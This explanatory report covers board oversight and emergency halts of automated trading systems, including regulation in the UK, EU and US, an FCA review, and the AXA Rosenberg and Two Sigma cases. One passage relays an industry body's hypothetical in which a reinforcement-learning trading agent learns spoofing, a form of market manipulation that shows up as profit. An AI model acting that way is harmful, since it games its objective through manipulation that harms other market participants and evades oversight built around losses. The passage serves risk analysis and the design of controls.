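# Board oversight and emergency halts of automated trading systems

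## How automated trading systems work and how they fail

An automated trading system is software that decides at least one feature of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size, and sends the order to market. Banks, brokers, hedge funds and specialist trading firms use these systems to trade shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. The software can act in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to check each order first. Firms therefore test the code before using it, limit the orders it can send, monitor its trading, and keep a way to stop all automated trading at once. A firm's board of directors is responsible for these controls.

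EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly, as trading in which a computer algorithm determines any individual parameter of an order with "limited or no human intervention". ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, interprets this definition in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A trader who approves every order by hand is still engaged in algorithmic trading if a computer chose the price or the quantity. The definition excludes programs that only point out opportunities for traders to take up manually, and simple routers that only pass orders to a trading platform. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception now. In this terminology, a trading algorithm is one set of instructions within a system, and a single system may run many.

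### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 500,000 shares in a company. The broker uses an execution algorithm to split the order into small ones and spread them over time, because a single order of that size would use up all the shares on offer at the best price and push the price up. A common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total value of the day's trades divided by the number of shares traded. To stay close to VWAP, the algorithm buys in proportion to forecast volume. If 12% of the day's volume is forecast for the first half hour, its target is 60,000 shares in that time.

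Each small order starts from market data, the stream of prices and quantities that the exchange publishes. Forecasting models use this data to make estimates, in this case of volume and of where the price will go in the next few seconds. Decision rules then turn the estimates into an order, such as to buy 400 shares now at no more than £10.02. Before the order leaves the firm, pre-trade controls automatically check that its price is close to the market, its size is below a maximum and the firm's total position stays within its limit. An order that passes goes through the gateway, the firm's connection to the outside, to the venue, which is an exchange or other trading platform. The venue matches the order with an offer to sell or holds it until one arrives. It then reports the purchase to the firm, the system updates its position, and the cycle begins again. Switching the software off cancels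 only orders that the venue has not yet matched, and completed trades usually stand.

A market-making algorithm quotes a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, say £10.00 and £10.02, and earns the difference when both sides trade. Between buying and selling, it holds shares that may lose value, so it adjusts its quotes to sell off any excess. Stopping the algorithm leaves the firm holding whatever it had bought and deprives the firm's customers of a source of prices.

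### Where AI sits today

The most detailed public description of AI in this chain is in *AI in Trading* (2026), published in February by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body through which market firms set standards of practice. The paper draws on discussions with practitioners at FMSB's member firms. Some firms use AI in support tools that don't interact with the market, for example to turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket. The most commonly cited use in trading itself is to forecast prices, volumes or the ease of trading, with conventional code acting on the forecast. FMSB gives the example of the VWAP algorithm described above, where AI may estimate the day's volume while ordinary rules split and schedule the order. Less often, AI is part of the decision rules themselves, for instance to choose among venues.

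FMSB gives the example of a currency dealer that streams buying and selling prices to clients. Large language models read news, central bank data and analysts' reports and summarize them as signals of market mood. These models are too slow to use close to the point where the dealer sets client prices, so several steps separate their output from the quote. Other models take in the signals, predict prices, compare the dealer's positions with its appetite for risk and estimate what a trade will cost. In the step closest to the market, the dealer times its orders and tilts its quotes using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. The dealer then applies limits on position, size and price. These limits contain no AI and operate independently of it, so they restrict the harm a bad model output can cause.

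On this evidence, FMSB argues that AI adds limited risk to systems that were already automated, and it sees no clear need at present for separate AI rules. But FMSB is an industry body describing its own members, and it gives no count of how many firms work this way. Its argument also has a gap, because limits on size or position bound the loss from a model but do not test whether its orders make sense, so a model that is wrong within its limits will pass every check. FMSB adds that market-facing AI remains under human supervision, which means that people watch the system and can step in, not that they approve each order.

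Firms have kept AI away from the final decision, according to later reports. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly (CNA, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). In November the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own (summarized in Chinese in 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026).

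The best source of figures is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It is the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies replied, and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, the only version with detailed questions about AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal without approval for each step, though firms use the term loosely. Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The same share, 80%, used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain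 actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these percentages describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Some respondents are insurers and other companies that may do little trading, so the share among trading firms could be higher. Execution algorithms that follow fixed rules are not AI agents, so the low figure for executing trades does not mean that people place the orders. A bank could send nearly all its orders by algorithm and still report that it has no AI agents executing trades.

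The survey also found that 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for AI from outside suppliers. Staff who do not know how a system works will be slower to notice that it has gone wrong.

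Another figure in circulation is that 52% of financial firms use agentic AI. It comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), whose industry sample was 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions around the world. The 52% combines the 29% of firms that were running pilots with the 23% that had gone further, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes these firms as "already experimenting". The 23% is therefore the nearest Cambridge equivalent to the British 80%, so the gap is wider than the 52% suggests.

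The difference between the surveys probably has several causes. The Cambridge report appeared six months earlier, in a year of fast adoption. The British respondents were all UK firms, and those with the most AI to report may have been the most likely to finish a long questionnaire. Their most common agents were productivity and coding tools, which another survey's respondents might have classed as generative AI. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors matters. Surveys within a single city also differ. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator found 30% of 20 large financial groups using agentic AI in July and August 2026, partly in trading-related work. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports 13% from a broader study there. None of these headline figures counts firms whose AI trades, and a director who hears one of them should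 first ask what the respondents meant by an agent.

### Faulty software, wrong instructions and outdated models

A software or deployment fault makes the system act in ways nobody intended. The code may contain an error, or sound code may be deployed incorrectly, with an old version left on one server or a test setting carried over into live trading. The faster the gateway can send orders, the faster the harm grows. A system that sends 100 orders a second, each worth $10,000, trades $60 million in a minute if all of them are filled. In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Faults on this scale are easy to detect because order counts and positions leave their normal range within seconds, but the cause is much harder to find. Staff may have to decide whether to stop the system long before they know which program is responsible. Less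 obvious faults can last much longer. A rounding error that costs a fraction of a penny per share can continue for months until somebody reconciles the accounts.

Automated trading software can cause harm by correctly carrying out a mistaken human instruction. If a trader adds three zeros to a quantity or types it into the wrong field, the algorithm splits up the order and sends it out as efficiently as it would a correct one. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created orders for $444 billion. An algorithm told to finish at once may do its damage in seconds, while one that spreads the order over a day leaves time to cancel. Technical monitoring is little help because the servers respond and the algorithm keeps to its plan. The mistake shows in the size of the order compared with the market or with the client's usual business. Traders seldom dispute the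 error once they look at the order, because they know what it should have been. Checking an order before it is sent is therefore more useful than raising an alarm afterwards.

A model that no longer fits the market is the slowest of these failures and the hardest to establish. The pattern the model learned has weakened, perhaps because competitors have found it too or because interest rates have moved to levels absent from its training data. When this happens gradually, it is called drift. The code runs as written, and the orders are the intended size and pass every pre-trade control. Losses build up over weeks or months, but a sound model has losing days too, so competent people can disagree about whether anything is wrong. FMSB points out that a firm can compare a forecast with what then happened even when nobody can explain how the model reached it, but the comparison needs many forecasts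 to be conclusive. Maintenance can also do harm. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations, each too minor to trigger new testing, can add up to a material, untested change in the model's output.

These speeds are only typical. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two corporate bond dealers let reinforcement-learning agents set their quotes. One agent treats a price movement caused by its own orders as an external signal, trades faster in response, and drives the price further. The harm could come as quickly as from a software fault, even though the code has no bug and no one has mistyped anything. In the same case, an agent learns that placing large orders and promptly cancelling them improves its chances of trading on the other side. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, and it would appear in the accounts as a profit, so an alarm triggered by losses would miss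 it. FMSB recommends separate controls that look for prohibited patterns of behaviour.

Different causes of unusual trading can look alike in the first minutes. A frozen data feed produces bad forecasts, as an outdated model does, and a large but genuine client order can resemble a runaway algorithm. A firm that insists on a diagnosis before it stops anything risks the losses that the fastest failure could cause in the meantime.

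### Who does what in the firm

Traders choose the settings of their algorithms and watch them during the day, while developers write and maintain the code. Staff in the risk function monitor trading risk. They do not report to the traders, because a trader whose bonus depends on a strategy has a reason to keep it running. Senior management, the executives who run the firm and report to the board, decide which markets to trade in and how much money to put at risk. The board is the group of directors who answer collectively for the firm; EU and UK rules call it the "management body". Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority. FMSB adds that each AI agent in the market should have a named owner of its code and a named business owner who oversees its use. ESMA states that, under EU rules, a firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it, and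 that the contract should let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

A trader may notice a runaway algorithm within seconds, and risk staff may notice when a limit trips. An executive gets a phone call some minutes later, and directors may first read about the failure in the papers for their next board meeting. When the cause is faulty code or a mistyped order, the board can therefore affect the outcome only through what it decided beforehand, especially the limits and who may stop trading without asking permission. If the cause is a drifting model, directors have time to take part, provided someone tells them about the losses while it is still unclear what they mean.

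## Making people responsible and reporting to the board

Regulators in the UK, the EU and the US require firms to make particular people responsible for automated trading, but they are much less specific about what those people must tell the board.

### Who answers for what

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, set out what it expects of directors in *SS5/18*, a 2018 supervisory statement. The board or its risk committee should approve the framework for overseeing algorithmic trading. Directors should understand the firm's algorithmic trading and the controls that matter most for containing its risks, and keep that understanding current. The statement also covers trading that other rules leave out, such as spot currency dealing.

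The board should identify the senior manager or managers responsible for algorithmic trading and ensure that the duty appears in their Statements of Responsibilities, which record what each senior manager answers for. UK regulators can take action against a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Below this level, the PRA expects every algorithm and every risk control to have an owner. The kill switch, which cancels a firm's unexecuted orders at once and stops new ones, also needs an owner, as does the firm's list of algorithms, which somebody has to keep accurate.

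Executives who share the top responsibility can blame each other when something goes wrong. For example, the head of trading might be responsible for the algorithms and the chief operating officer for the technology that carries their orders. If an algorithm then failed because a limit on that technology was too loose, each could blame the other. A board that allows this split should record who decides when the two disagree.

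The EU's detailed rules, known as RTS 6, are set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept when it left the EU. The first chapter, *General organisational requirements*, deals with accountability inside the firm. Article 1 requires clear lines of accountability for approving algorithms and for solving problems found through monitoring. Staff must be able to get instructions and carry them out quickly. Firms must separate trading desks from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

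Article 2 requires compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. Unless they can operate the kill switch themselves, they must always be able to reach whoever can. Under Article 9, the firm must review its trading systems and their controls every year and write a validation report, which senior management approves.

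None of these three articles mentions the board, so a firm can comply fully with Article 9 without its outside directors ever seeing the validation report. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, makes the board generally responsible for the firm's governance, but that duty does not require anyone to send the board the report.

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* illustrates the danger with a malfunctioning algorithm that sends $720 million of orders in the two minutes before staff notice. The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to review its controls at least once a year. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that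 the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

A chief executive who has signed the certificate can hardly claim not to know about the controls. But the certification is made only once a year, and a broker that changes its software every week could fall out of compliance soon afterwards. The rule gives the board no part in the certification, so directors who want to know what evidence the chief executive relied on have to ask.

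### Models and AI agents in US banks

US banks also have guidance on models, which covers the forecasts inside many trading systems. In April 2026 three banking agencies, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The volume forecast in the VWAP algorithm described earlier is therefore a model, but the fixed rules that split up the order probably are not.

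A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other AI. The footnote does not define "agentic", so a bank has to decide whether the term covers a reinforcement-learning program that sets prices without human approval. The agencies let the bank's risk management choose the controls for anything outside the guidance.

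The guidance is mild even for the models it covers. The agencies address it mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. They also accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if the bank considers safeguards such as tighter limits or closer monitoring. The governance section calls for clear roles, a list of models and adequate documentation but sets no duties for the board.

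The OCC, which supervises national banks, addressed the excluded technologies on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its examiners. It calls them "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that the framework creates no new requirements. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers of risk, which depend more on the harm a system could do and how freely it acts than on its technical sophistication. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the framework's example that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. The framework covers market activities, so it may apply to trading.

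Where the consequences could be serious, examiners may consider whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Examiners were already asking banks about kill switches in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Sources told Reuters that by October examiners wanted to know how banks approve AI agents' actions and how they can shut the agents down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). Directors of a large US bank should therefore have answers ready, although no AI-specific rule requires this. The OCC does not supervise hedge funds or independent brokers.

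### How information travels upwards

Suppose a broker buying shares for a pension fund replaces the model its VWAP algorithm uses to forecast the day's volume. News of the change must pass through several stages before it reaches a director.

Reporting to the board depends on the firm's inventory of its algorithms. For each one, the PRA expects a short description, the date of approval, the markets and desks it is approved for, any restrictions, and the name of the owner. A second inventory covers the risk controls. It should show whether each control only raises an alert or changes the trading, its current setting, how far staff can move that setting without permission, and who can authorise a bigger move. Directors will seldom read either inventory, but the figures they receive depend on both. If an algorithm is missing from the first, its changes and failures will probably be missing from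 those figures.

Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise any substantial update. For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what changed. The PRA adds that competent people who did not write the code should test it. Trading, risk and the other control functions should each sign off the risks that concern them, under both normal and severe but plausible conditions. All these people work below the board, and directors will hear of the change only if somebody reports it or includes it in a count.

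Two weeks later, the market closes early before a holiday. The new model does not account for the short day, and the algorithm sends orders for far too many shares in the first hour. A pre-trade control stops the orders, the trader switches back to the old model, and the client loses nothing. The event still belongs in the incident log, because the PRA defines an incident as any case where an algorithm or a risk control does not operate as intended, whether or not anyone loses money. A log of losses alone would omit near misses, which can reveal the same weaknesses as a disaster. The firm may also have to report the most serious incidents to the regulator.

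The annual validation report brings these records together. The risk function writes it with help from technical staff and must tell compliance about any deficiencies. The review covers the algorithms, the approval process, business continuity plans, and overall compliance. It includes a stress test in which the firm runs its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA asks for a self-assessment in which the firm states whether it considers itself compliant with each article of RTS 6. ESMA also wants national regulators to check how firms have taken AI into account. The article-by-article format makes omissions easy to spot, but a firm could declare itself compliant with the kill-switch article based on either last week's drill or a three-year-old manual, so readers also need to see the evidence for each answer.

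The firm's internal audit function, if it has one, audits the report, and senior management then approves it. The firm must remedy the deficiencies, but Article 9 sets no deadline for doing so, so a fix can be overdue only if executives set a deadline themselves.

The last step, from senior management to the board, is the least regulated. The PRA expects the risk function to identify, assess and report the risks of algorithmic trading, including what would happen if a fault stopped the trading or let it continue uncontrolled, but it does not specify a regular board paper. The yearly cycle is also slow. If the forecasting incident happened in January and the firm completes its validation report in December, directors could learn of it eleven months late, as one line among dozens. Incidents and changes need a quicker route to the board. The executives who decide what to report may also have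 reasons to leave something out.

### When small changes add up

Much of this reporting depends on someone deciding that a change is material, meaning large enough to require new testing and approval. Testing takes time, so developers have a reason to call a change minor. The PRA tells firms not to break a significant change into several smaller ones that each get lighter testing. The problem ESMA warns about with recalibration can arise even when no one is trying to avoid full testing.

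Recalibrating a model means re-estimating its settings from newer data. Suppose one setting controls how aggressively an algorithm trades, and the firm treats a change of more than 10% as material. The team re-estimates the setting every month, and it rises by 3% each time. Each change is well below the threshold, but after a year the setting is 43% higher than in the version the firm tested (1.03¹² ≈ 1.43).

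ESMA does not prescribe a remedy, but the firm could compare each new setting with the last version it fully tested instead of with last month's. With rises of 3% a month, the total rise would pass 10% at the fourth recalibration (1.03⁴ ≈ 1.13), so the firm would test the algorithm again after four months.

For a machine-learning model, the firm can run the tested and current versions on the same recorded market data and compare the orders they produce. Comparing settings may not help, because there can be thousands of them and individual settings may have no obvious meaning. If the current version sends orders twice as large on a volatile day, the change is material even if each step that led to it was small.

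ESMA counts as material any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Its examples include new decision rules, trading in a new market, a different alert threshold, a new data supplier and the retraining of a machine-learning component. Taken literally, this would cover nearly every recalibration, since recalibrating is meant to change what the model does. A firm that retrains a model every night can't repeat its full approval process each time. ESMA's briefing is non-binding and presents retesting after such changes as good practice to consider, so in effect each firm decides for itself which changes are material. A board can ask how the firm defines a material change and who set that definition.

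Software from outside suppliers makes this harder, because the supplier may change it without the firm's involvement. Steptoe notes that, under the OCC's framework, a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes through model updates, new prompts or third-party modifications.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

Little has been published about how well firms carry out these duties. The most useful evidence is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (21 August 2025). The FCA examined ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Its staff first read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to check whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6, how good the assessment was and what evidence supported its conclusions. They then requested data and met the firms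 to examine particular areas more closely.

Self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review. Most firms had complete inventories, documented procedures for deploying algorithms and a consistent definition of a material change, and all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Some went beyond RTS 6 requirements by sending every change, however small, to a senior manager for approval, or by checking past changes for any that staff should have classed as material but had not.

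Some other firms had not clearly documented what counted as a material change, and their boards received no management information about algorithm deployments. In certain cases nobody had recorded who owned the controls on orders and trades. Some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, including outsourcing and the training of compliance staff, and some firms were slow to fix deficiencies they had identified themselves.

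The FCA also found that compliance staff at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge traders effectively. This is partly because Article 2 requires only a general understanding of the algorithms. A compliance officer with that understanding knows what a market-making algorithm is for, but may be unable to tell whether a trader's explanation for an odd burst of cancelled orders is true. Article 3 of RTS 6 sets a higher standard, requiring risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge of the trading strategies, enough skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms. Boards that rely on compliance to check traders should ask about all three.

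The review doesn't show how common the weaknesses are. The FCA refers to "some firms" without giving numbers, and it does not explain how it chose the ten firms or link poor reporting to trading losses. It also relied heavily on documents, and a firm with excellent paperwork may still react slowly in an emergency. Owners of principal trading firms often come from trading, while directors of a large bank are much less close to daily trading and probably depend more on formal reports.

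The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, later disclosed that the regulator had used attestations with two firms. An attestation is a formal statement, usually by a senior person, that the firm has fixed or will fix a problem. The FCA evidently wanted a personal commitment from those two, but we can infer little from this about the other eight, all of which received individual feedback.

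### A one-page board report

Regulators already expect firms to collect most of the information the board's report needs, though RTS 6 and SS5/18 do not prescribe its form. ESMA wants firms to count how often their pre-trade controls are triggered and to keep indicators of how well the controls work. The PRA expects them to assess how quickly the kill switch takes effect. The table shows an invented report for a medium-sized broker. A hard block is a pre-trade control that a trader cannot override, and a soft block is a warning that a trader can override.

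| Measure | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms live | 38 | 42 |
| Changes to existing algorithms | 118 | 131 |
| Changes classed as material | 14 | 9 |
| Orders stopped by hard blocks | 1,310 | 1,260 |
| Hard blocks on the most-blocked algorithm | 120 | 510 |
| Soft-block warnings | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| Warnings that traders overrode | 4,220 (88%) | 4,940 (95%) |
| Incidents | 4 | 5 |
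| Incidents that a client or venue noticed first | 0 | 2 |
| Time to halt in the latest drill (target: 5 minutes) | 4 min 50 s | 9 min 40 s |
| Fixes overdue from the validation report | 3 | 3 |
| Delay on the oldest overdue fix | 50 days | 142 days |
| System availability | 99.97% | 99.98% |

System availability is a poor warning sign of a runaway algorithm, which needs a working system to trade. Availability would stay close to 100% while the firm lost large sums. The number of live algorithms is useful background, but it depends on how the firm counts them. ESMA warns that, without a shared definition, some firms may count many products and venues as one strategy while others claim to have thousands. The PRA wants every variation, such as a regional version, classed as a new algorithm.

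Total changes to the algorithms rose by 11%, but the number classed as material fell by more than a third. The developers may have spent the summer on routine maintenance, or they may have started to describe larger changes as minor. A director could ask who classified the changes and how far each algorithm has moved from the version that the firm last tested in full.

The total number of hard blocks looks steady, but a single algorithm now accounts for 40% of them, and somebody should explain why it keeps sending orders that get blocked. Blocks on all the other algorithms fell from 1,190 to 750. Their orders may have improved, but someone may instead have loosened the limits, which would be a problem. Traders now dismiss 19 out of 20 soft-block warnings, so either the warnings appear too easily or the traders have stopped reading them.

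One extra incident in a quarter means little, and a rising count may show that staff have become more willing to report. If directors treat every increase as a failure, staff will soon report fewer incidents, even though faults are just as common. The two incidents that outsiders noticed first are more worrying, because the firm's own monitoring apparently missed them.

The most important result is the halt drill, which took 9 minutes and 40 seconds against a target of five minutes. Suppose the firm's limits allow one algorithm to buy up to $3 million of shares a minute. It could build up a $29 million position in the time the drill took, compared with $15 million at the target time. If the board accepts an unintended position of no more than $20 million, the firm cannot currently keep within that maximum. If the price fell by 2% before the firm could sell the $29 million position, it would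 lose $580,000. Executives can propose a faster halt or a lower buying limit. At $2 million a minute, the same delay would produce a position of about $19 million.

The director should then ask how long each step took. If staff spent nine minutes finding someone with the authority to stop trading and the software needed only 40 seconds, better software won't help much. The board can shorten the delay by giving more people that authority.

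Three fixes were overdue in both quarters, but the oldest has now gone another 92 days without repair. The report should say what that oldest problem is, because an outdated manual matters much less than a kill switch that fails to reach one of the firm's venues. The risk function, rather than the trading desk, should compile the report because much of it describes the desk's performance.

### Can directors judge what they are told?

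A sceptic could accept everything in the table and still object that directors do not understand the trading systems they oversee. Some machine-learning models are hard to explain even for the people who built them. The FCA found full-time compliance staff who could not challenge traders effectively, and a director who gives the firm a few days a month is unlikely to do better. On this view, a duty to understand algorithmic trading produces signatures and minutes that give regulators and investors too much confidence.

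The PRA asks directors to understand the firm's algorithmic trading and its most important risk controls, and it asks firms to document their strategies in a form that the people overseeing them can follow. It does not ask directors to read code, and the most serious problem in the specimen report was found with one multiplication. Directors can assess how much the firm may lose before trading stops, whether losses so far match what executives led them to expect, and who has authority to call a halt.

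Limits on size or losses work best for software faults and mistyped orders, because they contain the damage whatever its cause. They work less well for a model that has slowly stopped working, since telling bad luck from a broken model takes statistics, and least well for market manipulation that makes money. Even setting a limit requires some expertise. Buying $3 million of shares a minute may go unnoticed in a very large company's stock but overwhelm the market for a small company's, and most directors will have to rely on someone else's advice.

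Directors therefore need someone who can question the people running the code. In the Federal Reserve's guidance, the US agencies call this "effective challenge" and say it requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. ESMA says that the head of a trading desk does not qualify, because he or she is not independent of the desk's traders, and neither does an IT department, because it lacks the powers to challenge them.

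A board doesn't need to know programming to find out whether it has such a person. It can ask the head of risk which algorithm the risk function last refused or restricted, and what happened afterwards. If the firm deployed 40 algorithms in a year and the risk function objected to none, the developers may have done careful work, or nobody may have looked closely. Someone with technical knowledge has to examine a few of the approvals to find out which. A director with a background in trading technology or an outside reviewer could do this. The FCA found that external auditors reviewed the self-assessments at some of the ten firms. This often led to recommendations, and the firms then tracked whether they were completed. A board with neither kind of help has to trust that the executives' report is accurate and complete.

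## When staff know of a fault and the board does not

Executives may leave a fault out of their report to the board because they do not know about it, or because somebody has decided to keep it quiet. The SEC has brought cases against two investment firms where staff knew of a serious weakness long before the firm dealt with it. At AXA Rosenberg, the founder told colleagues to say nothing about a coding error. At Two Sigma, staff raised a weakness openly, but the firm did not fix it for more than four years. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

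### AXA Rosenberg's missing risk control

AXA Rosenberg, based in California, invested in shares for pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions. Its model chose the portfolios largely without human involvement. One part of the model valued companies, another estimated risk, and an optimizer balanced the two to recommend which shares to hold. The risk part covered "common factors", influences such as an industry or a country that move many shares together.

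The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes the fault and its concealment. In April 2007 the firm's research centre introduced a new risk model. Some of its components sent figures to the optimizer as percentages and others sent decimals, but two programmers left out the step to convert the decimals. A risk of 5%, sent as 0.05, therefore counted as 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size. As a result, the optimizer gave almost no weight to common factors, and a portfolio could become concentrated in one industry without the model showing the danger. Nobody independently checked the programmers' code, and simulations before the launch did not reveal the error.

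In June 2009 an employee comparing a newer risk model with the 2007 version noticed unexpected results and traced them to the missing step. He reported this to a "Senior Official" and a few colleagues and argued for fixing the error immediately. A second order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), identified the official as the firm's co-founder and chairman. Rosenberg wanted to leave the error until the new model was ready, and told the staff to keep quiet. When the employee asked whether the global chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no.

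| Date | Who knew | Who could have stopped or corrected the model | What reached the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Nobody | The research centre, whose tests missed the error | Nothing |
| Late June 2009 | The discoverer, Rosenberg, the centre's director and a few colleagues | Rosenberg, who postponed the repair | The chairman knew but did not tell the board |
| Early September 2009 | Also a London team that had been testing the model, and some senior officers by the end of the month | The senior officers | Nobody told the chief executive |
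| 24 September 2009 | Only some members of the investment committee | The committee, which approved the correction for US portfolios | A proposed model change, with no mention of an error to some members |
| Early October 2009 | Rosenberg and others at a board meeting | The board, if it had known | Rosenberg's reply that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes |
| Late November 2009 | The chief executive | Nobody needed to, since the last portfolios had the correction by early November | An employee's account of the error |
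| 31 March 2010 | SEC examiners | | The board had begun a series of meetings on 26 March |
| 15 April 2010 | Clients | | |

The SEC does not say when the other directors learned of the error. A lawsuit by Guam's pension fund alleged that the board started the internal investigation after it heard of the cover-up, according to Courthouse News. If so, the directors knew of the error by December 2009, when the investigation began.

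Clients waited about nine and a half months after the discovery to hear about the error, and nearly half of that time came after the chief executive knew. The firm spent that time on the investigation and on legal advice about whether it had to disclose the error. It told the SEC at the end of the day examiners arrived at its offices. The firm had already corrected the error, so clients faced no new exposure to it, but they were still relying on false explanations when deciding whether to leave their money with the firm. In July 2009, staff had told one client that market volatility was to blame for poor returns.

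The error cost clients about $217 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios. It ran for 26 months before anyone found it and for another three to four months afterwards, so most of the loss had probably happened by June 2009. Prompt reporting would have saved clients some money, but an independent check of the code in 2007 could have saved far more. The firm repaid the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry. Stempel (2011) reported that the firm and Rosenberg later agreed to pay another $65 million to settle a client lawsuit, which brought the total to about $309 million.

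### Two Sigma's open database

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm, combines forecasts from many models to decide what to trade. It kept some of the models' parameters, the numbers that control how a model behaves, in a database. By March 2019, staff had recognized that many employees had unrestricted access to this database, which let them alter a model after the firm had tested and approved it. The SEC found in a January 2025 order that staff disagreed over the remedy and that the firm did not address the weakness until August 2023.

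By then Jian Wu, who built models at Two Sigma, had allegedly used the fault. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The altered models largely copied the forecasts of the firm's other models while appearing to produce new ones.

A copied forecast can look accurate because the original is accurate, but the firm then bets on the same forecast twice. If ten models each have a tenth of the weight and one starts to copy another, a single forecast gets a fifth of the weight. As a result, Two Sigma traded in amounts and concentrations that it had not intended.

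Criminal prosecutors allege that Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that the firm gave him inflated year-end pay of about $23 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). In a petition that ThinkAdvisor (2025) describes, Wu said he had received $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025.

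| Date | Who knew | Who could have stopped the changes | What reached the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2019 | Staff who saw that many employees could alter live models | Whoever controlled access to the database | Staff raised the weakness, but the firm settled on no remedy |
| November 2021 | Wu, who allegedly began altering models | Anyone who compared the live parameters with the approved ones | Nothing about the changes |
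| End of 2022 | Wu | As in 2021, a colleague who made that comparison | Results that earned Wu about $23 million |
| March 2023 | Clients who read the firm's regulatory filing learned that its founders were in dispute | The two founders, if they agreed | The founders' own disagreement about oversight |
| August 2023 | The firm | The firm, which now began to address the weakness | The weakness and the harm |

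The changes lowered returns in some funds and client accounts by about $165 million and raised them in others by more than $400 million. The net gain across the firm was at least $235 million, so an executive who watched only the total would have seen no problem. But the gains went to different clients from those who lost money, and Two Sigma repaid the $165 million. It also paid $90 million in penalties.

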